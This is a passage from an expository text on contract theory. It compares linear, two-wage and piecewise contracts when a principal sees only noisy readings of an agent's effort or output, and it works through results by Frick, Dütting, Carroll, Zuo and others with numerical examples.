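With enough readings, the principal can come close to the ideal without extreme punishments. *Monitoring with Rich Data* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2023) studies a risk-averse agent who makes one choice. The principal then receives n independent readings of that choice, such as automated scans of a product that a factory worker assembled or student reviews of a teacher. Wages cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

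As n grows, the gap between the cost of the best contract and the ideal cost shrinks roughly like e^(−Dn), where D measures how easily the readings reveal shirking. The gap shrinks at the same exponential rate under the best two-wage contract, but no faster than 1/n under the best linear contract, so the two-wage contract is always cheaper for large enough n.

The statistic D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the readings under shirking from those under work:

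D = Σ q ln(q/p),

where the sum runs over all possible readings. If the agent has several cheaper alternatives, D is the smallest of their divergences, which belongs to the form of shirking that is hardest to detect. Frick and colleagues use it to rank ways of monitoring. When the principal has enough data, a higher D is better for her whatever the agent's attitude to risk.

In the three-reading example, D is 0.275 if the inspector loses no files and 0.067 if he loses half of them. In the second case, the principal therefore needs about four times as many readings to close the gap at the same rate.

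Convergence rates don't show which contract is better for a particular number of readings, so Frick and colleagues also work through an example. The readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 if the agent works or 0 if he shirks. The agent has constant absolute risk aversion, and the ideal wage is 16.1. Their formulas give the following extra costs.

| Readings | Extra cost, linear contract | Extra cost, two-wage contract |
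|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.30 | at most 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.86 | at most 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.65 | at most 0.004 |

With very few readings, the linear contract can be cheaper than a lenient two-wage contract.

The difference comes from the risk each contract imposes on an agent who works. Under a linear contract, his pay varies with the average reading, whose variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/n. Under a two-wage contract, he gets the same high wage every time he passes, so his only risk is failing, and the probability of that falls exponentially in n.

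When data are plentiful, the pass mark should be lenient, because a shirker has little chance of passing even without the protection of a high one. The main problem is then false fails, which make a worker's pay risky. In the normal example, the principal should set the pass mark just above 0, the average reading for a shirker, instead of halfway between 0 and 1. Under this contract, unlike Mirrlees's scheme, shirkers almost always receive a moderately lower wage.

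Frick and colleagues suggest that real bonuses may follow this pattern. They cite Kissan Joseph and Manohar Kalwani's 1998 survey of firms that pay bonuses. The most common answer was that 75 to 100 percent of workers received one.

Whether a lenient or a strict inspection is more valuable can depend on the setting. Suppose a lenient inspection passes 99 percent of workers and 20 percent of shirkers, while a strict one passes 80 percent of workers and 1 percent of shirkers. Their values of D are 3.2 and 1.5, respectively, so a principal with many readings and a risk-averse agent prefers the lenient inspection. With a single reading, a risk-neutral agent, limited liability and a work cost of 12, she prefers the strict one because her expected payment is 12.2 rather than 15.0.

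If limited liability leaves even an agent who shirks better off than he would be without the job, false passes remain costly because they add to the agent's rent. Frick and colleagues find that a two-wage contract still achieves the best possible rate, but the pass mark should give equal weight to false passes and false fails. That rate is also slower. In the normal example it falls from 1/2 to 1/8, so the principal needs four times as many readings.

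All this requires each reading to be independent evidence about effort. If an inspector checks the same project 20 times, his errors may average out, but the luck that affected the project will not. At best, the principal learns the project's true outcome, as she would with perfect verification. To learn about effort itself, she needs readings from many projects with independent luck. If the inspector makes the same mistake every time, repeated checks won't reveal the outcome either.

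The result also assumes that the agent chooses from a finite list of actions. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) studies companies that pay people to label data for training language models and check n of their labels. When the annotator can choose any level of effort, the gap under the best two-wage contract shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). In a related annotation model, *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) finds that the gap shrinks at the faster rate of 1/n under linear contracts, although these give the company less control over the annotator's effort.

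A lenient pass mark does little to deter an agent from cutting his effort slightly, because he will still pass almost every time. To deter him, the principal has to move the pass mark closer to the reading she expects from a diligent agent, but then even a diligent agent will sometimes fail. A pass mark therefore works better when the agent can only work or shirk than when he can choose exactly how hard to work.

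### How much can a linear contract lose?

A principal might accept a linear contract that isn't optimal if she knew she would lose little by it. Dütting and colleagues showed, as noted in the first section, that with n actions the optimal contract earns at most n times as much as the best linear one. Their argument tracks which action the agent chooses as his share rises from 0 to 1.

As the agent's share of the outcome rises, he moves to actions with a higher average outcome and a higher surplus, which is the average outcome minus the cost of the action. At the share where he switches, he is indifferent between the old action and the new one, so the principal gets the whole increase in surplus. The highest possible surplus is the sum of at most n such increases, counting the surplus of his first action as one, so at least one of them gives the principal at least 1/n of the total.

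The worst case looks like this:

| Average outcome | Cost | Surplus | Share the agent needs | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

The principal earns at most 1 from any linear contract. If each action leads to its own outcome with certainty, she can instead keep 2.8 by paying 97.2 for an outcome of 100 and nothing for any other outcome.

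In this example, both outcomes and costs rise steeply from one action to the next. Dütting and colleagues prove that linear contracts perform badly only when there are many actions and both ranges are wide. If the highest average outcome is less than twice the lowest, the best linear contract earns at least half the maximum surplus. If it is less than four times the lowest, the guaranteed share is a quarter, and if less than eight times, a sixth, with the denominator rising by 2 for each further doubling. A similar bound applies to the range of costs. Limiting the number of possible outcomes doesn't limit the loss, which can be arbitrarily large with only three.

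These bounds assume that the principal sees the outcome. They still hold if she sees only an unbiased reading that is never negative, because such errors change neither what a linear contract earns her on average nor the maximum surplus. But such a reading must be 0 whenever the outcome is worthless, which rules out false passes.

False passes can make the bounds fail even when there are only two actions. Suppose shirking always produces a project worth 1, work always produces one worth 47, and the readings come from the inspector who loses half the files. Paying the agent to work costs 46 under a linear contract, so the principal keeps 1 whether or not he works. Under the bonus contract, she pays 33.3 and keeps 13.7, nearly 14 times as much. If she could see the outcome, the optimal contract could earn at most twice as much as the best linear one.

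Uncertainty about the agent's ability can make linear contracts more attractive. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) studies a risk-neutral agent who privately knows his cost per unit of effort. If he gets a share α of the outcome, he behaves as if he owned the whole project but his cost were 1/α times as high. With a share of one half, an agent with a cost of 3 acts like an owner with a cost of 6.

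The principal can use this to bound her loss. Let q be the proportion of agents with costs below some level k, and let η be the proportion of the maximum surplus that comes from agents with costs above k/α. Given a share α, every agent with a cost below k produces at least as much as an owner with a cost of k/α would. The principal keeps the remaining share, 1 − α, so her payoff is at least:

(1 − α)ηq × maximum surplus.

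The number of actions doesn't appear in this formula. The important condition is that the surplus doesn't come almost entirely from agents with the lowest costs. Alon and colleagues show that a wide range of costs isn't enough to ensure this. If costs are uniformly distributed between 1 and 100 but only agents with costs very close to 1 are worth motivating, the principal effectively knows the relevant agent's cost, and a linear contract can again perform badly.

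If the density of costs never increases and the lowest cost is zero, a linear contract earns at least a quarter of the maximum surplus. If the lowest cost is positive, it earns at least a ninth, as long as agents with costs up to three times the lowest contribute no more than a third of the surplus. These fractions may exaggerate the loss, because they are measured against the whole surplus, which no contract may be able to capture.

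The linear contract is exactly optimal when costs are uniformly distributed from zero up to a level at which the agent is not worth motivating. The principal has to leave rent to lower-cost agents, so she wants an agent with a cost of c to act like an owner with a cost of 2c. A share of one half makes every agent do so.

Alon and colleagues also assume that the principal sees outcomes without error, but their guarantees still hold if the readings are unbiased and never negative. The linear contract with a share of one half remains optimal in the uniform case, because the principal can't earn more from a noisy inspection than from seeing the outcome itself.

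*On the Performance of Linear Contracts* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2007) numerically compared linear and fully optimal contracts for a risk-averse agent over a large grid of cases. Output in the model follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of skewed curves, with a mean of p times the agent's effort. When p was at least 1, the best linear contract always earned the principal more than 90 percent of the optimal profit. The comparison excluded cases where the principal's profit, even under the optimal contract, was less than a tenth of the agent's reservation utility, the utility he would get by refusing the job.

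However, their "linear" contracts can include a threshold below which the agent gets nothing. In their main example, the best such contract pays nothing for output below 4.09 and 87.9 percent of any output above that. It earns the principal 3.73, about 99 percent of the 3.77 she could earn with the optimal contract. The best contract that pays a fixed share of all output sets the share at 25 percent and earns her only 1.85, or 49 percent of the optimal profit.

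The threshold helps because it lets the principal avoid paying for low readings that a shirker could easily produce. The same is true in the three-reading example, where a contract that pays 40 for each unit above 1 is identical to the best bonus.

Bose and colleagues assume that everyone can see output. Their calculations would also apply to a noisy reading of output if it followed the same gamma distribution and had the same mean as output at each level of effort. They describe p as the productivity of effort, but it also determines how precise the reading is, since the standard deviation equals the mean divided by √p. The condition that p is at least 1 therefore means the standard deviation is no larger than the mean. At p = 0.1, where the standard deviation is about three times the mean, a linear contract with a threshold is only guaranteed to earn 82 percent of the optimal profit.

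## Is a linear rule still best when the noise distribution is unknown?

The pass marks in the previous section work because the principal knows how likely each reading is under each action. If she knows only the average reading for each action, she can't tell which readings are strong evidence that the agent worked. A linear contract then guarantees her the highest worst-case payoff, if any distribution of readings with those averages is possible. If she knows a little more about the errors, for instance that they don't depend on effort, a contract that pays nothing for low readings can guarantee her more.

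### Why the worst readings lie at the ends of the scale

Suppose an inspector scores the agent's work from 0 to 10. Both parties are risk neutral and limited liability holds. The principal knows what each action costs the agent, what it is worth to her and what score it gets on average. The agent also knows how the scores are distributed.

The principal can't rule out that the inspector gives only 0s and 10s. In that case, an action with an average score of 6 gets a 10 six times out of ten. If the contract pays w(s) for a score of s, the agent's average pay for this action is 0.4w(0) + 0.6w(10), which lies on the straight line between the payments for 0 and for 10. The same is true of every other action, so the agent behaves as if the contract were that line, whatever it pays for scores in between.

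Under an affine contract, the average payment depends only on the average score, so the principal earns the same amount however the scores are scattered. The original contract therefore can't guarantee her more than the affine contract does. If the affine contract slopes upward, she can lower every payment by w(0), so that a score of 0 pays nothing, without changing the agent's choice. If it slopes downward, it pays more for worse work, and she would do better to pay nothing.

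In the first section's example with outcomes of 0, 1 and 7, a contract that paid 3 for a 7 left the principal with about 2.29 when the probabilities turned out badly. A linear contract with a slope of 3/7 would earn her the same amount.

Dütting and colleagues proved the theorem for any costs and average outcomes, and any set of possible outcomes that includes zero. Their proof compares distributions over three outcomes, but Zuo points out that the lowest and highest outcomes are enough, which makes the proof shorter. *Combinatorial Contracts (2021)* extends the result to an agent who can take several actions at once. If the lowest possible outcome is above zero, the best contract pays a share of the amount above that minimum. If only two outcomes are possible, the average outcome determines their probabilities, so the distribution is known.

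The theorem's argument about outcomes also applies to inspection errors. It holds even if the principal knows exactly how likely each outcome is, as long as all she knows about the inspector is that his scores are right on average for each outcome. An inspector who scores an outcome of 6 as a 10 60% of the time, and as a 0 otherwise, is right on average. The principal can't rule out such an inspector, so no contract based on the scores can guarantee her more than the best linear one.

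### Zuo's proof for several tasks

In Zuo's model, the principal values the agent's effort directly and uses the readings only to set his pay, so the model covers pure measurement error. The agent can also divide his effort among several tasks, each with its own reading.

With several readings, there are more than two possible results. Suppose an agent passes each of two inspections half the time. A bonus for passing both would pay out half the time if the passes always coincided, but not at all if they never did. A fixed payment for each pass would cost the same on average in either case.

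Zuo's method works for any number of tasks but is easiest to follow with one. Suppose effort a runs from 0 to 10, costs the agent a²/20 and is worth a to the principal. The reading equals effort on average. The principal is considering a pass-mark contract that pays 3 for a reading of 5 or more.

The proof starts with the most that the agent could earn on average at each level of effort, under any distribution whose average reading equals his effort. With an effort of 2, he does best if the reading is 5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, which pays 1.2 on average. With an effort of 5 or more, he might pass every time and earn 3. The maximum average payment therefore rises by 0.6 per unit of effort up to 5 and is flat after that. This curve is the contract's concave envelope, the lowest concave curve that never falls below the contract.

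Next, Zuo looks for the effort at which the envelope exceeds the agent's cost by the most. Here it is 5, since each unit up to that point adds 0.6 to the envelope and costs at most 0.5, while further effort adds nothing. At this effort, some straight line touches the envelope, never falls below it, and has a slope equal to the cost of one more unit of effort. The line is:

0.5 + 0.5s.

An agent on this affine contract would also choose an effort of 5. Zuo calls such an effort a self-inducing action and proves that every contract has one.

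The last step is to choose a distribution under which the pass-mark contract performs no better than the line. Zuo has the self-inducing action produce readings only where the line touches the original contract, so here an effort of 5 always gives a reading of 5. The agent earns 3 under either contract and cannot do better with any other effort, so he chooses 5 and the principal keeps 2. If the pass mark were 8, the line would touch the contract at 0 and 8, and the matching distribution would mix those two readings.

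The affine contract leaves the principal with 2 under every distribution, so the pass mark can't guarantee her more. She can then drop the fixed payment of 0.5, which leaves a linear contract with a slope of 0.5 that always earns her 2.5. The pass mark actually guarantees her zero, because the bonus isn't worth working for if an effort of nearly 5 gives readings just below 5 and greater effort only occasionally gives a 10.

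Because the agent is risk neutral, the best slope doesn't depend on how noisy the readings are. The principal still pays for not seeing effort, however. In the example she could keep 5 if she saw it, twice the 2.5 that the linear contract earns. Zuo gives a general formula for cases where the value of effort grows with its k-th power, with k below 1, and its cost with its m-th power, with m above 1. The best linear contract then earns this fraction of what she could earn by seeing effort:

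m^(−k/(m − k)).

If value grows with the square root of effort and cost with its square, the fraction is 79 percent.

### When idle agents can get good readings

In Zuo's main model, readings are never negative and average zero when the agent does nothing, so an idle agent always gets a reading of exactly 0. This rules out false passes for such an agent.

Zuo remarks that the average reading need not equal effort. The proof needs only small changes if the principal knows how the average depends on effort and the relationship is well behaved, for example concave. This more general version allows for false passes. With a single reading, the argument from the two ends of the scale also covers them, as long as readings of 0 and 10 remain possible.

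The linear contract then still has the best guarantee, but a lower one. If the inspector loses one file in five and makes up scores for the lost files that average 5, the average reading becomes 1 + 0.8a.

| Average reading | Best slope | Effort | Idle agent's average pay | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 5.0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 0.8a | 0.63 | 5.0 | 0 | 2.50 |
| 1 + 0.8a | 0.55 | 4.4 | 0.55 | 1.91 |

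As with pass-or-fail inspections, the principal loses because of what an idle agent gets, not because the response to effort is weaker. Here, an idle agent gets an extra point on average.

She could avoid this loss if she knew that no reading was ever below 1. An idle agent's reading would then always be exactly 1, and she could pay 0.625 of any excess over 1 and keep 2.5 again. But if an idle agent's readings average 1 because they are usually 0 and occasionally high, subtracting 1 from each reading would make some payments negative, which limited liability forbids.

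### When the agent sees the error before he acts

An inspector who gives only 0s and 10s makes larger errors for some outcomes than for others. Many real errors are simpler and add or subtract a random amount that doesn't depend on what the agent did. Carroll and Meng study this case, assuming that the agent sees the random amount before choosing his effort. For example, a builder may know about coming delays, and an employee may know whether his appraiser will be strict or lenient.

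In the model, the outcome equals the agent's effort x plus a shock ε. The principal knows only that the shock averages zero and never falls below a negative number L. Both parties are risk neutral, and limited liability holds.

If a linear contract gives the agent a share α of each unit, he works until one more unit of effort costs him α, whatever shock he has seen. His effort is therefore constant, and since the shock averages zero, the principal knows what she will earn on average even if she doesn't know the noise distribution. Carroll and Meng call a contract reliable if it leads to the same effort after every shock.

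Outcomes can be as low as L, so the contract has to pay α(y − L) to keep payments from going negative. Suppose effort costs x²/2 and L is −0.2. The agent then chooses an effort of α, and the principal's guarantee is:

(1 − α)α − 0.2α.

This is highest at α = 0.4, where it equals 0.16.

She can do better with a contract that pays 80 percent of any outcome above 0.2 and nothing below that. The agent now chooses an effort of 0.8 after every shock. The table compares the two contracts.

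| Shock | Outcome, linear | Pay, linear | Principal keeps | Outcome, piecewise | Pay, piecewise | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 1.8 | 1.28 | 0.52 |

Under both contracts, the amount the principal keeps is linear in the shock, so only the average shock affects her expected payoff. The piecewise-linear contract guarantees her 0.32, twice as much as the linear one.

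The linear contract is wasteful because it leaves the agent a profit even after the worst shock, when he gets 0.16 for effort that costs him 0.08. Under the piecewise contract, an agent who has seen the worst shock gets 0.32 for effort that costs him 0.32. The principal can safely pay nothing for outcomes below 0.2 because an agent who works never produces less than 0.6. Using this flat part to get an effort of 0.4 would already raise her guarantee to 0.24. Because effort then costs her less, she can also ask for more of it, which adds the remaining 0.08.

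### The worst-case shock

Carroll and Meng prove that if shocks have no upper limit, no contract can guarantee more than the best reliable one. With effort cost c(x), the best guarantee is the maximum over x of:

x − c(x) + L·c′(x).

The proof finds one distribution of shocks under which no contract earns more than this. An agent who has seen a good shock could pass it off as a worse one by working less, so whenever the principal asks for more effort after a given shock, she has to leave more profit to agents with better shocks. How much this costs her depends on the probability of a better shock divided by the probability density at the given shock. If that ratio is the same at every shock, she faces the same trade-off after each one and wants the same effort.

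The exponential distribution has this property. In the example, the worst-case shock is −0.2 plus an exponentially distributed amount with mean 0.2, so about 63 percent of shocks are negative and a few are large and positive. The ratio is always 0.2, so after every shock the principal wants the effort that maximizes x − x²/2 − 0.2x, which is 0.8. The best contract for this distribution earns her 0.32.

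The principal has to know a lower limit on the shocks because she can't fine the agent. To give him strong incentives after the worst shock, she has to pay him for his luck after better ones. In the example this costs her 0.16 on average, the slope (0.8) times the gap between the worst shock and the average one (0.2). If the worst shock were −0.5, her guarantee would fall to 0.125, and at −1 it would be zero. With no lower limit, no contract can guarantee her a profit.

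A reliable contract is no longer optimal if shocks have an upper limit, but it may be very close. Asking for more effort after the best possible shock leaves no extra profit to an agent with a better one, so the principal should ask for the efficient effort after that shock and less after worse ones. If shocks in the example lie between −0.2 and 0.2, effort in Carroll and Meng's solution rises from about 0.72 to 1, and the solution guarantees 0.324, compared with 0.32 for the reliable contract. As the upper limit rises, the best contract approaches the reliable one.

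They say a weakness of using reliability to explain linear contracts is the need for a lower limit but no upper one. In the example, the flat part of the contract doubles the guarantee, which suggests that it is a bigger problem for that explanation.

### If the shock affects only the reading

In Carroll and Meng's model, the shock ε changes the outcome that the principal receives. If ε is an inspection error instead, she receives x but pays according to a reading of x + ε, so she keeps x − w(x + ε) rather than x + ε − w(x + ε). The difference is ε, which averages zero under every distribution she considers. The agent's pay and costs are the same in both cases, so he makes the same choices. Every contract therefore has the same guarantee, and the theorem carries over.

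The guarantee of 0.32 also holds if the agent doesn't see the error before he acts, because an effort that is best for him after every possible error is also best on average. But some other contract might guarantee more in that case, since the proof that no contract can guarantee more than 0.32 assumes that he sees the error first.

If the principal knows only that readings average x and never fall below −0.2, a hardworking agent's readings might include −0.2, so her best guarantee is the linear contract's 0.16. If she also knows that the error doesn't depend on effort, she can rule out such readings for an agent who works, stop paying for low readings and guarantee herself 0.32.

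### When neither party knows the distribution

So far the agent has known how his pay depends on his effort, at least on average. But he may be as unsure as the principal when the technology is new or the inspector is untried. Dumav and Khan (2019), in *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts*, study a model in which each action could lead to any of several distributions of output. The agent knows at least as much as the principal, and both judge a contract by its worst case.

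Under a nonlinear contract, the agent and the principal can have different worst cases. Suppose work costs the agent 2 and produces either 5 every time or an even chance of 0 and 10, and neither party knows which. If the principal pays 4 for any output of at least 5, the agent's worst case is the gamble, which pays him only 2 on average. The principal's worst case is the steady 5, which leaves her with 1. Under a linear contract with a slope of 0.4, both parties' expected payoffs depend only on average output, which is 5 either way. The agent still gets 2 in his worst case, but the principal now gets 3 in hers.

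Dumav and Khan conclude that a linear contract gives the principal the best guarantee, and that an affine one does if the agent is risk averse and equally uncertain. They derive the share from a lower bound on what she keeps:

√(cost of the action / its worst-case average output).

For work that costs the agent 2, the share is 63 percent if the work produces at least 5 on average and 71 percent if it produces at least 4. In the example, 40 percent was enough because an idle agent produced nothing. The larger share protects the principal against an agent who knows that a less costly action is better than she thinks. Greater uncertainty about output therefore raises the share, whereas more noise lowers it in the standard model with a risk-averse agent.

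However, their conditions for linearity are too weak, because they require only that each action could lead to more than one distribution. Suppose outcomes lie between 0 and 7, and both parties know only that three actions with costs of 0, 1 and 2 have average outcomes of 0.1, 4 and 6. The best linear contract guarantees the principal 3. Suppose she instead pays slightly more than the amount by which the outcome exceeds 4. For the two cheaper actions, the agent's worst case is a steady outcome that earns him nothing. For the most expensive action, it is a steady 6, which earns him just over the action's cost of 2, so he chooses that action. The principal's worst case is then a mixture of 0s and 7s, in which she pays about 2.6 on average and keeps about 3.4.

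The nonlinear contract does better because the agent's pessimism makes moderate effort look worthless to him. If the principal thinks the agent might know the true distribution, she can't rely on that pessimism. The argument from the two ends of the scale applies again, and no contract can guarantee her more than 3. But if she is almost sure of the distribution herself, a nonlinear contract that was much better than a linear one remains better.

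Dumav and Khan add that their reasoning may fail if the principal knows more than the agent, as when an experienced firm hires a beginner.

A linear rule can also fail to be best when the inspector's bias is unknown. Suppose work costs the agent 2 and always produces 5, while idling produces nothing. The inspector always scores either one point too high or one point too low, but never gives a negative score. Under a linear contract, the agent's worst case from working is a reading of 4, so he needs a slope of 0.5 to be willing to work. The principal's worst case is a reading of 6, for which she pays 3 and keeps 2. If she instead pays 2 for any reading of at least 4, she keeps 3 with either inspector. Under the linear contract, low readings hurt the agent but save the principal money, so the two no longer share the same worst case.

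Zuo sets a stricter test for teams in which each member's work is essential, requiring the members' efforts to remain an equilibrium under every distribution that fits the known averages. If any member's contract isn't affine, the only equilibrium that passes is one in which nobody works. This is because, for any positive effort, there is some distribution under which small changes in effort don't affect a member's average pay, so he could work slightly less without losing anything.

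### Learning the distribution from experience

A principal who hires repeatedly can try different contracts and learn from the results, so she doesn't have to choose a contract for the worst case. Dütting and colleagues describe a 2023 theorem by Zhu and five co-authors on how quickly she can learn this way when she sees each outcome. The measure is her regret, which is how much less she earns in total than if she had used the best contract of the same type from the start.

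If the principal uses only linear contracts, her regret over S rounds can grow as slowly as roughly S^(2/3). With general contracts and m possible outcomes, it can't in general grow more slowly than S^(1 − 1/(m + 2)). With ten outcomes, halving her average regret per round takes about 8 times as many rounds with linear contracts and at least 4,096 times as many with general ones.

Linear contracts are easier to learn because a principal who sets the share slightly too high loses only a little. With a general contract, a small change in most directions can lead the agent to switch to a much worse action. The principal can therefore learn the best linear contract more quickly, but it may not be the best contract overall.

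## Is a linear rule still best when the agent's options are unknown?

A principal often knows only some of what an agent could do. If she sees the true outcome, a linear contract gives her the best worst-case guarantee. This remains true if an inspector sometimes fails good work, as long as the average reading is proportional to the outcome and worthless work never passes. If worthless work can pass, the guarantee falls. If there are also more than two possible outcomes, a contract with a pass mark can guarantee more than any linear contract.

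Dütting and colleagues compare this result with the one from the previous section. In the earlier result, the principal knows every action's cost and average outcome, but not how outcomes vary around that average. In this one, she knows everything about a few actions and nothing about the rest.

### What a fixed share guarantees

Suppose work costs the agent 12 and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and a success is worth 40. The only other option the principal knows about is doing nothing, which costs nothing and yields nothing. (In the first section's example, a shirker still succeeded one time in five. She could then guarantee herself 8 by paying nothing, which is more than she could guarantee by offering him any fixed positive share.)

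If the principal were sure that these were the agent's only options, she would pay a bonus of 15 for a success and keep 20 on average. But this bonus only just covers the agent's cost of working, so if he also has a free method that succeeds 1 percent of the time, he will prefer it, and she will keep 0.25 on average.

A larger share protects her against this. If she pays a share α of the outcome, the agent can always earn αE[y] − c by working, where E[y] is the average outcome of work and c is its cost. He will choose another action only if it pays him at least as much. Since no action has a negative cost, his average pay must then be at least αE[y] − c. She keeps (1 − α)/α for every unit she pays him, so her guarantee is:

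(1 − α)/α × (αE[y] − c).

| Share | Bonus | Agent earns at least | Average outcome is at least | Principal's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.612 | 24.5 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 12 | 16 | 4 |

With a bonus of 24.5, the worst case is a free method that succeeds about 31 percent of the time. The agent would earn 7.6 on average from this method, the same as his average pay from working minus his costs.

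Multiplying out the guarantee gives E[y] + c − αE[y] − c/α. This is highest when α² = c/E[y], so the best share and the resulting guarantee are:

α = √(c/E[y]), guarantee = (√E[y] − √c)².

If the principal knows several productive actions, she should base the share on the one with the largest √E[y] − √c, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose the agent could also do a simpler job that costs him 2 and yields 16 on average. Its surplus is 14, compared with 20 for the original job, but it guarantees her 6.7 with a share of only 0.35.

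### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, proved that no contract has a better guarantee than the best linear one. He started with an arbitrary contract and found a linear one whose guarantee is at least as good.

For example, suppose the outcome can be 0, 20 or 40, and work yields these with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The average outcome is still 32 and work still costs the agent 12. The principal considers a contract that pays 25 for an outcome of 40 and nothing otherwise. By working, the agent earns 17.5 − 12 = 5.5 on average, after the cost of work.

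In the worst case, the agent earns an average of 5.5 from the lowest possible average outcome. This happens when the agent has a free action that yields 40 with probability 0.22 and 0 otherwise. The average outcome is then 8.8, so the principal keeps an average of 3.3.

On a graph with the outcome on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis, the support line runs from the origin to the payment of 25 at an outcome of 40. It has a slope of 0.625 and lies on or above the contract everywhere. Because the contract never pays more than the line, the principal always keeps at least 0.6 for each unit she pays, and her guarantee of 3.3 is 0.6 × 5.5.

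If she adopts the line as her contract, she still keeps exactly 0.6 for each unit she pays. But the agent now gets 12.5 for an outcome of 20, so he can earn 8 by working instead of 5.5, and her guarantee rises to 0.6 × 8 = 4.8. Paying more for the middle outcome helps her because the agent will now choose an unknown action only if it earns him at least 8.

In general, Carroll shows that for any contract w with a positive guarantee that is at least as good as paying nothing, there are numbers κ and λ, with λ positive, such that:

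y − w(y) ≥ κ + λw(y), for every outcome y.

The contract's guarantee is κ plus λ times what the agent can earn from known actions. The support line, (y − κ)/(1 + λ), may include a fixed payment, which the principal can drop without changing the agent's choice. If every known productive action can lead to every outcome, only linear contracts are optimal.

### What the result depends on

The argument for a linear rule requires the agent's unknown options to be varied enough to include the worst case. Carroll shows that the principal needs to fear only one additional action, but that action could be anything. If she knew that every option was close to one she had already thought of, the argument would fail. *Contracting with Unknown Technologies* considers more limited uncertainty, with a worst-case technology and a baseline one. The efficient contract there can be debt, equity (which corresponds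 to a linear contract) or a mixture, depending on how far apart the two technologies are.

The result also requires limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 20 and guarantee itself the whole surplus from the known work. A linear contract with a fixed fee can still be best for other reasons. In *Robust contracting under double moral hazard*, Carroll and Bolte (2023) find this when both parties must put in effort that a contract cannot specify.

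Some undesirable actions may also benefit the agent directly. For instance, if he might be able to steal the entire output, no contract guarantees the principal anything. The theorem still covers small private benefits, which have the same effect as raising the cost of every action by a constant.

Carroll proves that the principal cannot improve her guarantee by offering a menu of contracts, even though the agent knows his options and she doesn't. A buyer can use a menu to learn about a supplier's skill when only the supplier knows it. The principal would gain from knowing the agent's options before choosing a contract, but no menu gives her that advantage.

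Parts of this reasoning appear in earlier models. Carroll credits Peter Diamond with a closely related argument from 1998, in which an agent who has chosen his level of effort can pick any distribution of outcomes with a given average at no extra cost. The worst-case criterion is older. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) describes a Soviet tradition that used it from the early 1970s, when Yu. B. Germeier analyzed games in which one player first announces how he will respond to the other's choice.

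### When the principal knows what good results must cost

The worst case in the example is a method that produces an average of 12.4 at no cost, which may be implausible. Under Carroll's second theorem, the principal can rule out such methods if she knows the minimum cost of producing any given average result.

Suppose she knows that an average outcome of m costs the agent at least m²/128. The best share is now 0.625. The agent can earn 8 by working, and an alternative must pay him at least as much after costs:

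0.625m − m²/128 ≥ 8.

The smallest m that satisfies this is 16, so the principal keeps at least 0.375 × 16 = 6. Knowing the minimum cost raises her guarantee from 4.8 to 6.

The theorem also allows her to see other measures besides the outcome, such as hours worked or materials used. The minimum cost may depend on the average of each measure, as long as it is a convex function of those averages. The best contract is then affine in the outcome and the other measures together:

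w = α₁y + α₂z₂ + … + αₖzₖ + β.

A contract of this form may not be affine in the outcome alone. In Carroll's example, the principal knows that high output is expensive to produce steadily but may be cheaper to produce erratically. The square of output then counts as a second measure, and the best contract is quadratic in output.

Peng and Tang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Contract Design*, give a formula for the weights. The outcome gets a weight of (1 + λp₁)/(1 + λ) and each other measure gets λpᵢ/(1 + λ), where λ comes from maximizing the guarantee and pᵢ is how fast the minimum cost rises with the average of measure i. In the example with one measure, λ is 1 and p₁ is 0.25, which gives the share of 0.625. If λ were 1 and each extra hour worked raised the minimum cost by 3, the contract would pay 1.5 per hour.

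A measure that gives the principal no information about costs gets no weight. One that rises when costs fall gets a negative weight, which can make some payments negative. Limited liability then requires a fixed payment, and this may change the best weights.

An inspector's imperfect reading could be one of the measures in this theorem, but the outcome y must be another. A principal who sees only the reading cannot use the contract, because it includes a payment for y.

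### Adding inspection errors

Carroll's argument can be extended to a principal who sees only an inspector's reading of the outcome, although the calculations below are not in his paper. They assume that an unknown action can change the outcome but not the inspector's error rates, so the agent cannot fool the inspector.

The principal can't guarantee herself more when outcomes are verified with error than when they are verified perfectly. Any rule that pays the agent based on readings gives him an average payment for each true outcome, and none of these averages is negative. Both parties' expected payoffs are therefore the same as under a contract that pays those averages based on the true outcome, and Carroll's theorem applies to that contract. In the example, no rule based on readings can guarantee more than 4.8.

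To reach this limit with a linear contract, the principal must make the agent's average pay exactly αy, which is zero for a worthless outcome. Since she can't offset a positive payment with a negative one, she must pay nothing for any reading that a worthless outcome could produce. If a strict inspector fails half of all good projects but never passes a bad one, the principal can double the bonus to 49 and still guarantee herself 4.8.

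Now suppose that bad projects sometimes pass. Let the outcome be 0 or Y, and let α be the true share, meaning how much the agent's average pay rises when the outcome rises by one unit. The bonus is then αY/(t − f), the usual correction for a pass-or-fail inspection. An agent whose project fails still receives this bonus with probability f, so his average pay for a bad outcome is αk, where:

k = fY/(t − f).

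This amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect his choice. An unknown action must still have an average outcome of at least E[y] − c/α for him to choose it. The principal's guarantee becomes:

(1 − α)(E[y] − c/α) − αk = E[y] + c − α(E[y] + k) − c/α.

The best share is now:

α = √(c / (E[y] + k)),

and the guarantee is E[y] + c − 2√(c(E[y] + k)), as long as this is positive. No other deterministic contract does better, because with two readings every contract is a bonus plus a fixed payment.

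| True pass rate t | False pass rate f | k | True share | Bonus | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
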